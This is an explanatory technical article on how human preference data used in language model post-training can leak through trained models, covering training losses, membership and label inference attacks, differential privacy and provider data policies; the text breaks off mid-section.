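# Privacy leakage from human preference data in language model post-training

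## What preference data is, how it trains a model, and how leakage is measured

Human preference data records what people asked a language model, what the model answered, and which of two answers they preferred. Developers use it in post-training, which turns a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus into an assistant. Preference data provides much of the information about how people want the assistant to behave.

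Some of these records are intimate. A prompt can contain a diagnosis, and a choice between two answers can reveal a political view or a private plan. In *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023) raised the concern that a model might learn one user's instructions and repeat them later. Because a model depends on its training records, releasing it or letting the public query it can reveal information about them. Researchers can measure how much an outsider can infer about a record from the model, and developers can limit this leakage with some loss of quality.

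### One record

Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot: "I take lithium for bipolar disorder and I have just found out I am pregnant. What are my options?" The chatbot shows her two answers side by side. Answer A explains how doctors adjust and monitor lithium during pregnancy. She clicks answer B, which explains this more briefly and adds a paragraph on ending the pregnancy.

The developer now holds a preference pair, meaning a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The click is the preference label, a single bit. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, the format guide for the post-training library TRL, lists three text fields for such a record: prompt, chosen and rejected. The click has no field of its own. It is recorded only by placing Answer B under "chosen" and Answer A under "rejected", so swapping the two answers would reverse her recorded choice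 without changing the text of either.

She wrote the prompt, the model wrote both answers, and she chose between them, though in many projects a paid contractor makes the choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT with 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. Most of the prompts came from customers using a web interface, where OpenAI repeatedly notified them that their data could be used to train further models. OpenAI filtered the training prompts for personally identifiable information, but a filter that looks for names and phone numbers would miss the lithium question, which contains neither.

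### What each stage reads

InstructGPT was trained in three stages, using separate datasets of about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts respectively. A record's exposure depends on which stage it is used in.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers word by word. At OpenAI, contractors wrote the examples, but a developer can also make one from a preference pair by dropping the rejected response and keeping the question and the preferred answer. SFT on the woman's record would then train the model to write out Answer B. Her question would serve only as context in a pipeline like the one *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, describes, where the training loss covers only the assistant's turns. A developer who doesn't mask the user's turns in this way trains the model to reproduce her words as well.

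The developer next trains a reward model on the question, both answers and the click, so that it can score any response. In the reinforcement learning stage of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), the developer supplies only the question. The policy, which is the language model under training, writes new answers to it, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues described their data for this stage as having no human labels. At this stage, the woman's click can affect the policy only through the reward model's scores.

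Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy without a separate reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups it with methods that take gradient steps directly on preference data, so the policy itself trains on the question, both answers and the label.

| Stage | What it reads from the woman's record | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Her question as context, Answer B as the text to reproduce | A model that often becomes the reference model |
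| Reward modelling | Her question, both answers, her click | A reward model |
| Reinforcement learning (RLHF) | Her question only | The aligned policy |
| DPO | Her question, both answers, her click | The aligned policy |

Real pipelines mix and repeat these stages. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production systems rarely run them only once, because developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. One record can therefore feed several rounds of training. When no SFT model is available, the standard DPO recipe also uses each pair twice in one round, first to train the reference model on the chosen response and then to run DPO.

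Other pipelines use far less human data than the 2022 design. The OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's DPO data consisted of 125,000 pairs made with a heuristic, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 synthetic conversations. Rufus-Air uses RLHF as the last of eight stages. It takes 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but does not train on that dataset's responses or labels, because an existing open reward model supplies the scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning altogether for reasoning and agent work. Assessing a particular model therefore starts with finding out which stages it went through and whose preference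 judgments, if anyone's, were used in them.

### The loss functions

A reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a person prefers one option to another. Every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$. The chance that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of one point gives 0.73. Training looks for scores that make the recorded clicks likely, by minimizing

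$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the reward model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the file of preference pairs, $y_w$ for the chosen response (the winner), $y_l$ for the rejected one (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over the file.

This loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to the lithium question would not change it. Chang and colleagues ran one reward model over several public datasets. In one, the average scores were 17.06 for chosen responses and 12.08 for rejected ones, while in HH-RLHF they were −4.23 and −8.41. A single score is therefore nearly useless for inferring which response a person chose, and the gap between the two scores is what should be examined.

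The reinforcement learning stage then maximizes the score while keeping the policy close to where it started:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{prompts}},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big].$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ after prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, usually the SFT model. $\mathcal{D}_{\text{prompts}}$ is the file of prompts. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's own responses, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes it. The file supplies only the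 prompts $x$. The policy generates each response $y$, and answers A and B do not appear in the objective.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that this problem has an exact solution. The best policy takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solve that for the reward, and it equals $\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Since Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two rewards, the extra term cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $h_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, which is positive when training has made that response more likely. Averaged over the file of pairs, the loss is

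$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

Small numbers make this concrete. Take $\beta=0.1$, the paper's default, and suppose the reference model gives Answer B a log-probability of −40 and Answer A one of −38. (These are natural logarithms, summed over every token of the answer.) Before training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. Some training later the policy gives B −37 and A −43. B's log-ratio is now 3 and A's is −5, so the loss on this record is

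$$-\log\sigma\big(0.1\times 3-0.1\times(-5)\big)=-\log\sigma(0.8)=-\log 0.690=0.371.$$

If she had clicked A, the loss under the same two models would be $-\log\sigma(-0.8)=1.171$. Anyone who has both answers and can obtain the four log-probabilities can compute both losses, and the smaller loss suggests that she clicked B.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2025) argued in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* that DPO would overfit the preference pairs more than PPO and produce models that are easier to attack, because DPO trains the final policy on the pairs and PPO does not. This argument applies only to policies. A reward model trains on the pairs as directly as a DPO policy does, so using PPO afterwards does not protect a developer who publishes the reward model.

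### Three kinds of leakage

Membership inference means using a trained model to decide whether a record the attacker already has was in its training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines this as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh one from the same source, and the attacker guesses which it is. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on the record is low. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. For example, if a developer trained only on conversations from a psychiatric clinic's app, an attacker who confidently identified a question about lithium as a member could infer that its author was a patient at the clinic. For preference data, Feng and colleagues distinguish attacks on a prompt and one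 of its responses from attacks on the whole preference pair, including its label.

Extraction means making a model output text from its training data, and the attacker doesn't need a copy of that text to begin with. For example, someone types "I take lithium for" and the model completes the woman's sentence. An attacker can also generate a lot of text and keep whatever a membership test flags as training data, which is why Carlini and colleagues regard membership inference as the foundation of stronger extraction attacks. Extraction in this sense applies to policies but not to reward models, which output a number instead of text.

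Label inference means working out which of two known responses a person chose. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses, but not the choice, and can inspect the trained model and its intermediate checkpoints. In the invented record, the attacker would be trying to learn whether a pregnant woman preferred the answer that mentioned ending the pregnancy, and the model might reveal this without repeating any of her question.

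An attacker can infer a label correctly without any leakage, because people's choices are partly predictable and a reward model is trained to predict them. Membership inference mostly avoids this problem. In the averages from Chang and colleagues above, the chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones in both datasets. The model may have memorized individual choices, or it may have learned what most people like. An attack shows leakage only if its guesses are more accurate than those the attacker could have made without the person's record.

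### Scoring an attack

An attack usually gives each record a score, and the attacker labels records above a chosen threshold as members. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds as the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

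That number is an average over people, and privacy harm is rarely spread evenly. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks with the same average accuracy. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else, while Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on any user. In a training set of a million people, Attack A fully exposes a thousand of them, and Attack B is practically useless against anyone. AUROC also hides this difference, since Attack A's is only about 0.5005. At an FPR of 0.001%, however, random guessing would flag 0.001% of the members, and Attack A flags about 0.101%, a hundred times as many.

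The average can also overstate leakage. When Carlini and colleagues tried the simple low-loss attack on an image classifier, it reached 60% accuracy but found no members at an FPR of 0.1%. The attack was good at recognizing records that had not been in the training set. Carlini and colleagues recommended reporting the TPR at a low FPR, and *ImpMIA* (2025) describes recent work as having adopted this as the primary measure.

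TPR at a low FPR should also be read alongside the base rate, the share of candidate records that are members. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that low-FPR results overlook how rare members usually are. For example, if an attack has a TPR of 5% at an FPR of 0.1% and half the test set are members, 98% of the records it flags are members. If only a thousand of a million candidate records were in the training data, the same attack flags 50 members and 999 non-members, so fewer than 5% of the flagged records are members. The objection is weaker when the attacker is testing a single record and already has good reason to think it is a member. The test set must also be large enough to measure a low FPR. With 500 non-members, one false positive gives an FPR of 0.2%, so the test cannot measure an FPR of 0.1%.

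### Differential privacy

A failed attack shows only that one attack failed. Differential privacy (DP) limits all of them at once, by limiting how much the result of training can depend on any one record. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in a single record: $D$ contains the lithium conversation and $D'$ does not. A randomized training procedure $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-DP if, for every pair of neighbours, taken in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results,

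$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ is the privacy budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=0$, the woman's record makes no difference to the outcome. The second number, $\delta$, is an allowance for failure. It has to be very small because a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability $\delta$, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with $\varepsilon=0$. With 100,000 records and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, this procedure would expose one person on average.

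Developers meet the definition of differential privacy by adding randomness, for instance with DP-SGD, which adds noise to the training gradients, or with randomized response, which randomly flips some of the labels before training. Developers also choose what counts as "a single record". If the protected unit is the label, neighbouring datasets contain the same questions and answers and differ only in which answer the annotator chose in one comparison.

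The definition limits the TPR an attack can reach at a given FPR. If $S$ is the set of models on which the attack outputs "member", the inequality becomes $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$. At an FPR of 0.1% with $\delta=0$, the definition allows a TPR of at most 0.27% when $\varepsilon=1$ and 99.97% when $\varepsilon=8$.

The guarantee also limits how confident an attacker can become that a record was in the data. The attacker's odds are the probability that the record was in the data divided by the probability that it was not. With $\delta=0$, seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so an attacker who starts from even odds can reach a certainty of at most $1/(1+e^{-\varepsilon})$. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) uses this bound to help people choose $\varepsilon$. Jiang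 and colleagues prove the same odds bound for guesses about a label.

| ε | Largest factor on the odds | Highest certainty from a 50% suspicion | Highest certainty from a 0.1% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

These figures are upper bounds that hold even against a very strong attacker, described in the privacy blog *Ted is writing things* as one who knows every record in the database except the target's. Real attackers know less and may fall far short of these bounds. But at $\varepsilon=8$, the guarantee alone rules out almost nothing for an attacker who starts with a 50% suspicion, so any reassurance has to come from evidence about actual attacks.

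The attacker's starting suspicion matters because DP does not lower it. If most people in the woman's position would prefer Answer B, an attacker can guess that she did too, and would guess the same if she had never used the chatbot. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) therefore argues that someone deciding whether to release data should focus more on how far the release shifts an attacker's belief than on the final belief. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, stated the guarantee precisely in terms of these updated beliefs and showed that it also covers the version with $\delta$.

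Two properties make DP usable in a pipeline with several stages. Post-processing means that anything computed from a DP result, without going back to the protected data, keeps the same guarantee. Composition means that privacy losses on the same data add up, so two releases with budgets $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ together satisfy DP with a budget of $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$. If the woman's conversation goes into SFT, reward modelling and reinforcement learning, each with a budget of 4, her total is 12. Wu and colleagues kept their total at the budget of a single stage by assuming that each person contributes to only one of the three datasets, an assumption worth checking for in any DP claim about a whole pipeline.

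## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A developer has to decide which part of a record the privacy guarantee should cover before choosing a training algorithm, and an auditor has to make the same decision when choosing a test. The decision depends on where the records came from. Every part of the lithium conversation is confidential, but in some other preference data the prompts are public and only the clicks are sensitive.

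### Four settings

Paid annotators often compare answers to public prompts. Jiang and colleagues give the example of TL;DR, a summarization dataset that OpenAI used. Each prompt is a public Reddit post, a model writes the candidate summaries, and an annotator picks one. The private information is the annotator's choice and identity, because a choice on a political or ethical question can expose someone to harassment or discrimination at work. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) adds the case of investment advisers, whose ratings of a model's recommendations may reveal their strategies and appetite for risk.

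When people rate their own conversations with a product, as in the lithium example, everything is secret, including whether the conversation is in the training data.

When experts write demonstrations instead of choosing between answers, the private information is in their text. A doctor writing example answers might describe a real patient or methods that a hospital would not publish. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on this text, so the obvious risk is that someone could extract it from the model.

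The last setting is reinforcement learning on confidential tasks. A company might train a model to fix bugs in an unreleased product, with a program checking each fix. The model writes the responses during training, so the company's secrets are the prompts and any reference answers the checking program uses.

Real projects mix these settings. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers who assess users' chats also suggest better responses, so one record can hold both a user's private question and a reviewer's demonstration.

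### What providers do with ratings

A thumbs up is usually collected along with the conversation it rates. OpenAI trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating even if the user has opted out.

Anthropic asks users of its consumer products to choose whether it may train on their chats. Its page *Is my data used for model training?* covers ratings separately and doesn't make their use depend on that choice. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's ID, and may train on it. It promises not to combine the feedback with the user's other conversations.

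When a Gemini user submits feedback, Google can collect more than the conversation being rated. Users can turn off a setting called Keep Activity to stop Google from using their future chats to improve its models. If they then submit feedback, Google still collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and data from connected apps. Trained reviewers read this material, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years, disconnected from the account. A user who complains about a recipe could therefore also expose a medical question from the same morning to reviewers.

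Microsoft separates the rating from the text more carefully in its office software. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, it records only the thumbs up or thumbs down until the user presses Submit. It then always receives the prompt and response, but receives the chat history and files only with the user's permission. In the consumer version of Copilot, Microsoft trains on signed-in adults' conversations unless they opt out or live in one of several excluded countries. It removes names, contact details and sensitive personal data before training. Users cannot opt out of human review. Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* gives aggregated thumbs up and thumbs down selections as an example of what its models can learn from.

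Business customers have more protection by default, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on their data unless they agree. But Anthropic treats a thumbs up or down as agreement for that conversation, so one employee's click can make a confidential conversation available for training. The owner of an Anthropic Team or Enterprise plan can turn ratings off. At OpenAI, an account owner has to turn on feedback sharing for the API, the service programmers use to access its models.

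These policies cover what a company may do with a conversation, but not how much a trained model reveals about it. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't specify on these pages which training stage uses a rated conversation, or how they turn a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer into training data. Anyone assessing the risk from outside should assume that the prompt, the answer and the rating are all used in training.

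### Why removing names may not be enough

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported in September 2026, based on leaked OpenAI documents, that people were reading ChatGPT prompts to improve the company's models, and that some of the chats contained sensitive personal information. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these contractors see no usernames, but that a summary of the user's stored memories appears above the prompt and sometimes shows what the person has used the chatbot for and where they may live. OpenAI runs a filter to remove personal information before contractors see the chats, but acknowledges that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers.

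Such filtering does not settle a company's obligations under European law. Constantin cites a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice assessed the duty to inform people from the position of the company that collects their data. That duty does not depend on whether a contractor could work out who wrote a prompt.

Annotators face a related problem when a dataset replaces their names with permanent code numbers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduced Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in five countries. Its records link each annotator's choices. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset with 1,500 annotators.

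An annotator's code number links everything that person did in a dataset. Community Alignment's annotators wrote their own prompts after the first turn of each conversation, and they explained their choices in 44% of comparisons. If one of those texts mentions a small town and an unusual job, a reader who recognizes the author can use the code number to find all of that person's other choices. Those choices are also unusually informative about the person's values. Zhang, Milli and colleagues had a model write candidate answers that represented diverse values, because choices between similar answers reveal little about what people value.

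Survey answers that don't state an annotator's demographics may still reveal them. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (Jaggi, Murali and colleagues, 2024) predicted demographics from answers about matters such as which forums annotators used and whether they considered toxic content a problem. The predictions were right 63% of the time for gender and 48% for political stance, compared with 52% and 40% for a baseline that always guessed the most common answer. For LGBT status, the method did far worse than the baseline, at 38% against 81%. The largest gain was for race, at 47% against 9%, but this result is hard to believe. The most common of $k$ categories must cover at least $1/k$ of the people, so a 9% baseline requires at least twelve categories, none covering more than 9% of annotators.

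Survey answers are also more direct evidence about a person than clicks on a chatbot's responses. In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) worked from the labels themselves, averaging those given by each of 1,481 annotators in a sentiment dataset and sorting the averages into five clusters. The prevalent demographic features differed between clusters, though this doesn't reveal any one person's age or race.

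Their prediction results show more clearly that labels reflect the individual annotator. Given only a text, a small language model predicted an annotator's sentiment label correctly 47.1% of the time. Adding information about the annotator and their other labels raised this to 64.6%. For annotators who were not in the training data, the same information lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 37.9%, so the model had learned the habits of particular people. The gain varied by task and was under two percentage points on tweets about politics and Covid-19.

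Both experiments show that a collection of answers can be sensitive even when no single answer is. However, they started from the annotators' own answers rather than from a model trained on them, and neither used preference pairs. To exploit this through a trained model, an attacker would have to recover many labels and know which ones came from the same annotator. A model trained on surveys might also reveal the opinions of a whole group without exposing anyone's individual answers.

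### What the attacker holds

A model that is safe from a member of the public can still be exposed to someone who downloads it. What the developer has released determines which tests an attacker can run, and an auditor should run those tests first.

| What the attacker holds | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The policy's text output | Extraction by prompting, and rough membership guesses from how closely the output matches a known record |
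| Token probabilities | Membership inference from the loss on a known text, and a comparison of two known responses |
| The policy's weights | All of the above for any text and without query limits, plus tests that use gradients |
| The reference model, in addition to the policy's probabilities | Membership and label inference from how far training moved each response |
| Intermediate checkpoints | The same comparisons at several points in training |
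| The reward model | Label inference and membership inference on pairs, from the gap between two scores, but no text extraction |

The reference model matters because a policy may favour an answer for reasons unrelated to anyone's choice. Suppose the policy gives Answer B a log-probability of −32 and Answer A one of −38. An attacker with only these numbers would guess that the woman chose B. But if the reference model gave B −30 and A −40, training has made B less likely and A more likely. The log-ratios are −2 for B and 2 for A, so A is the better guess. When developers start from a public model, anyone who can obtain the policy's probabilities can make this comparison.

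Differential privacy doesn't require the developer to predict which of these an attacker will have, but it covers only what the private procedure produced. If a developer flips labels at random before training, post-processing extends the guarantee to every checkpoint and reward model trained on the flipped labels, but not to a second reward model trained on the original labels. Jiang and colleagues also make the guarantee conditional on keeping the procedure's random choices hidden, so a leaked log of which labels the developer flipped would undo it.

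Some privacy risks come from people who work for the developer. Contractors who read raw conversations learn their contents no matter how the developer trains the model, so protection against them depends on filtering and access controls. Randomized response can protect the user's preference label, but not the text, if software on the user's device randomly flips the label before sending it. The developer then receives only the randomized label, along with the original text.

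### Label, record, prompt or person

Two developers can both claim ε = 1 and offer very different protection, because ε applies to one privacy unit and they may have chosen different units. A guarantee that covers one label suits data with public prompts, but it doesn't protect a private question in a prompt. A guarantee that covers a whole record also protects the prompt and both responses.

A prompt can appear in many records. In Community Alignment, at least ten people annotated each of 2,582 prompts. If a developer protected each record at ε = 1, the guarantee for a prompt in ten records would weaken to ε = 10. Making the prompt the unit of protection means limiting the combined effect of everything derived from it. In reinforcement learning, this includes every response the policy generates for the prompt and every training pass over it.

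When the unit of privacy is the person, neighbouring datasets differ in everything one person contributed. Zhang, Lei and colleagues also define a narrower version for public prompts, which covers all of one person's labels but none of the text. Under either version, it must be clear whose data is protected. If a contractor rates a stranger's conversation, a guarantee for all of the contractor's labels leaves the stranger's text unprotected.

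The choice between one label and one person changes the budget enormously. Suppose a developer privately collected as many labels per person as Community Alignment did, and protected each label at ε = 1. Randomized response would keep each true label with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%. Under simple composition, the budget for someone who gave 67 labels is

$$\varepsilon_{\text{person}} = 67 \times 1 = 67.$$

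At ε = 67, the definition allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of about $10^{29}$, which is no protection. Exact accounting for randomized response, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, lowers the total ε only to about 58.

This is a real weakness, not just the result of a conservative calculation. If every comparison set a religious answer against a secular one, and one annotator always chose the religious answer, about 49 of the 67 labels would still favour the religious answer after randomized response. An attacker who saw these noisy labels and guessed from the majority would identify the annotator's leaning more than 99.9% of the time. Someone who sees only the trained model has less information, but the guarantee of ε = 1 per label does not rule out the same inference.

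To give the whole person ε = 1 by the same method, the developer would have to split the budget across 67 labels, leaving about 0.015 for each. Randomized response would then keep the true label 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Zhang, Lei and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of people, their error bound for this method grows with the square root of the number of labels per person, which is why they designed a separate user-level algorithm.

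A developer can also cap the number of labels each person contributes. A cap of ten labels at ε = 1 each would bring a person's total ε down to 10. That cap would leave at most 36,030 of the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment.

Label privacy can also fail when annotators choose among more than two answers, such as the four in Community Alignment. Developers commonly pair the chosen answer with each of the other three. The chosen answer is then the only one in all three pairs, so anyone who knows the pairs can identify it, no matter how thoroughly the developer randomizes the labels. To avoid this, the developer has to fix the pairs before the annotator chooses, or randomize the four-way choice itself.

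The table matches each setting to a unit, a first test and a type of training. If one person contributes several records, the unit should cover all of them.

| Setting | Secret | Privacy unit | Test to run | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators comparing answers to public prompts | The choice and the annotator's identity | All labels from one annotator, or one label if each person gives only one | Label inference on the policy and any released reward model | Randomized response for single labels, a user-level label method for many |
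| Product users rating their own conversations | Everything, including whether they took part | Everything from one user | Membership inference on the whole pair, extraction and label inference | DP-SGD that clips each user's combined gradient, at every stage that reads the records |
| Experts writing demonstrations | The text | All text from one expert, or all text about one patient or client | Extraction and membership inference on the SFT model and the final policy | DP-SGD during SFT |
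| Confidential tasks in reinforcement learning | The prompt and any reference answer | One prompt with everything derived from it, or all prompts from one client | Membership inference and extraction on prompts | Private reinforcement learning that limits each prompt's total influence |

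## Testing whether a preference pair was in the training set

To test directly whether a developer trained on the lithium conversation, an auditor needs the question, both answers, the recorded choice, and probabilities from the policy and the reference model. Feng and colleagues turned these into a membership score called PREMIA (preference data membership inference attack). In their experiments, the score could be used to distinguish training pairs from other pairs well after DPO on a hard task, but barely at all after PPO. Later work has confirmed that DPO leaks membership, though usually less than Feng and colleagues' highest figures suggest.

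### The PREMIA test

For a single response, PREMIA divides the policy's probability by the reference model's:

$$\rho_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

DPO on a pair should push this ratio up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one. The test therefore flags a chosen response as a member if its ratio is above one threshold, and a rejected response if its ratio is below another. For a whole pair, the score is the difference between the two ratios, and the test flags the pair if the score is above a third threshold:

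$$\Delta\rho=\rho_{y_w}-\rho_{y_l}.$$

In the earlier invented example, training moved the log-probability of Answer B, which the woman chose, from −40 to −37, and the log-probability of Answer A from −38 to −43. The ratio for B is $e^{3}=20.1$ and the ratio for A is $e^{-5}=0.007$, so the pair scores 20.1. Suppose the auditor sets a threshold by scoring 1,000 pairs that the developer certainly did not train on, and ten of them score above 6. A threshold of 6 then has a false positive rate of 1%, and the test flags the woman's pair. If the auditor mistakenly thought she chose A, the score would be −20.1 and the test would miss the pair.

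Because PREMIA subtracts ratios rather than log-ratios, two pairs with the same DPO loss can get very different scores. If training made both answers less likely, with a log-ratio of −1 for the chosen answer and −9 for the rejected one, the gap between the log-ratios is 8, as in the lithium pair, so the DPO loss is the same. But the PREMIA score is only $e^{-1}-e^{-9}=0.37$. Once the rejected answer's ratio is close to zero, pushing it down further hardly changes the score, which then depends almost entirely on the chosen answer's ratio.

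*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (Yang, Liu and Li, 2026) avoids this by subtracting log-ratios. It also divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, so long answers don't dominate. If Answer B has 40 tokens and Answer A has 50, the lithium pair scores $3/40+5/50=0.175$. An auditor can compute both versions from the same four log-probabilities.

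A policy that has learned human preferences will also favour the chosen answer in pairs it has never seen. The test therefore works only to the extent that training shifted the policy toward the chosen answer more on the training pairs than on similar new ones.

### Results after DPO and PPO

Feng and colleagues used two sets of preference pairs, neither of which records an individual's private choice between responses. One came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and the answer with more votes counted as chosen. The other came from the film site IMDB, and the response with more positive sentiment counted as chosen.

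For Stack Exchange, they gave each model two passes of SFT on the chosen answers from 80,000 training pairs. They then used the same data for DPO or PPO and took non-members from a separate evaluation set. These are the results for Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters:

| Model after | AUROC, chosen answer | AUROC, rejected answer | AUROC, whole pair | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
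| SFT only | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −1.953 |
| SFT, then PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.771 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.93 | −1.035 |

After DPO, the pair test distinguished training pairs from other pairs well, but after PPO it performed close to chance. Comparing with the reference model made a large difference. Six older membership tests, including a simple check for low loss, reached AUROCs of only 0.54 to 0.60 on the chosen answers after DPO.

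PPO also earned the higher reward, but this comparison may favor PPO because a reward model produced the scores, and PPO trains the policy to raise a reward model's scores. The two methods were about even on word overlap with human answers. PPO did better on ROUGE (0.457 against 0.443) and DPO did better on BLEU (0.360 against 0.338).

On IMDB, the pair test mostly failed even after DPO. Its AUROC fell from 0.77 for the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.69 for the largest, and was 0.50 to 0.56 for models with three to seven billion parameters. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the ease of the task. Mistral-7B distinguished chosen from rejected responses with over 90% accuracy after a fifth of one pass through the data, so training required little memorization of particular pairs. On Stack Exchange, larger models were no safer, with a pair AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.90 for the smallest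 GPT-2 model.

Auditors should test the chosen and rejected responses separately as well as the pair, because a pair test that fails to detect membership doesn't show that a record is safe. For the seven-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA on IMDB, the pair test had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, but the single-response tests reached 0.59 for chosen responses and 0.61 for rejected ones.

The lithium choice is probably closer to Stack Exchange than to IMDB. A model can learn quickly that people want positive film reviews, but no simple rule predicts which of two competent medical answers one woman will prefer.

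### The argument that DPO overfits more

Feng and colleagues also formalize their argument that DPO overfits the preference pairs more than PPO does. They bound how far each policy's reward falls short of the best possible. Let $e_r$ be the error in the learned reward, $e_x$ the error from having only a sample of prompts, and $e_y$ the error from having only a sample of responses.

| | Largest shortfall on the training pairs | Largest shortfall on new data |
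|---|---|---|
| PPO | $2e_r+2e_y$ | $2e_r+2e_x$ |
| DPO | $2e_r$ | $2e_r+2e_x+2e_y$ |

(The paper states the PPO bound on training pairs with $e_x$, but its proof derives $e_y$, which the table uses.) DPO's bound is lower than PPO's on the training pairs and higher on new data, which is the pattern overfitting produces. The paper then argues that a policy with a lower loss on its training records gives an attacker more information to exploit.

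The argument makes the result plausible but doesn't prove it, because the table contains upper limits, and a higher limit for PPO doesn't mean that PPO's actual shortfall is larger. The assumptions also have problems.

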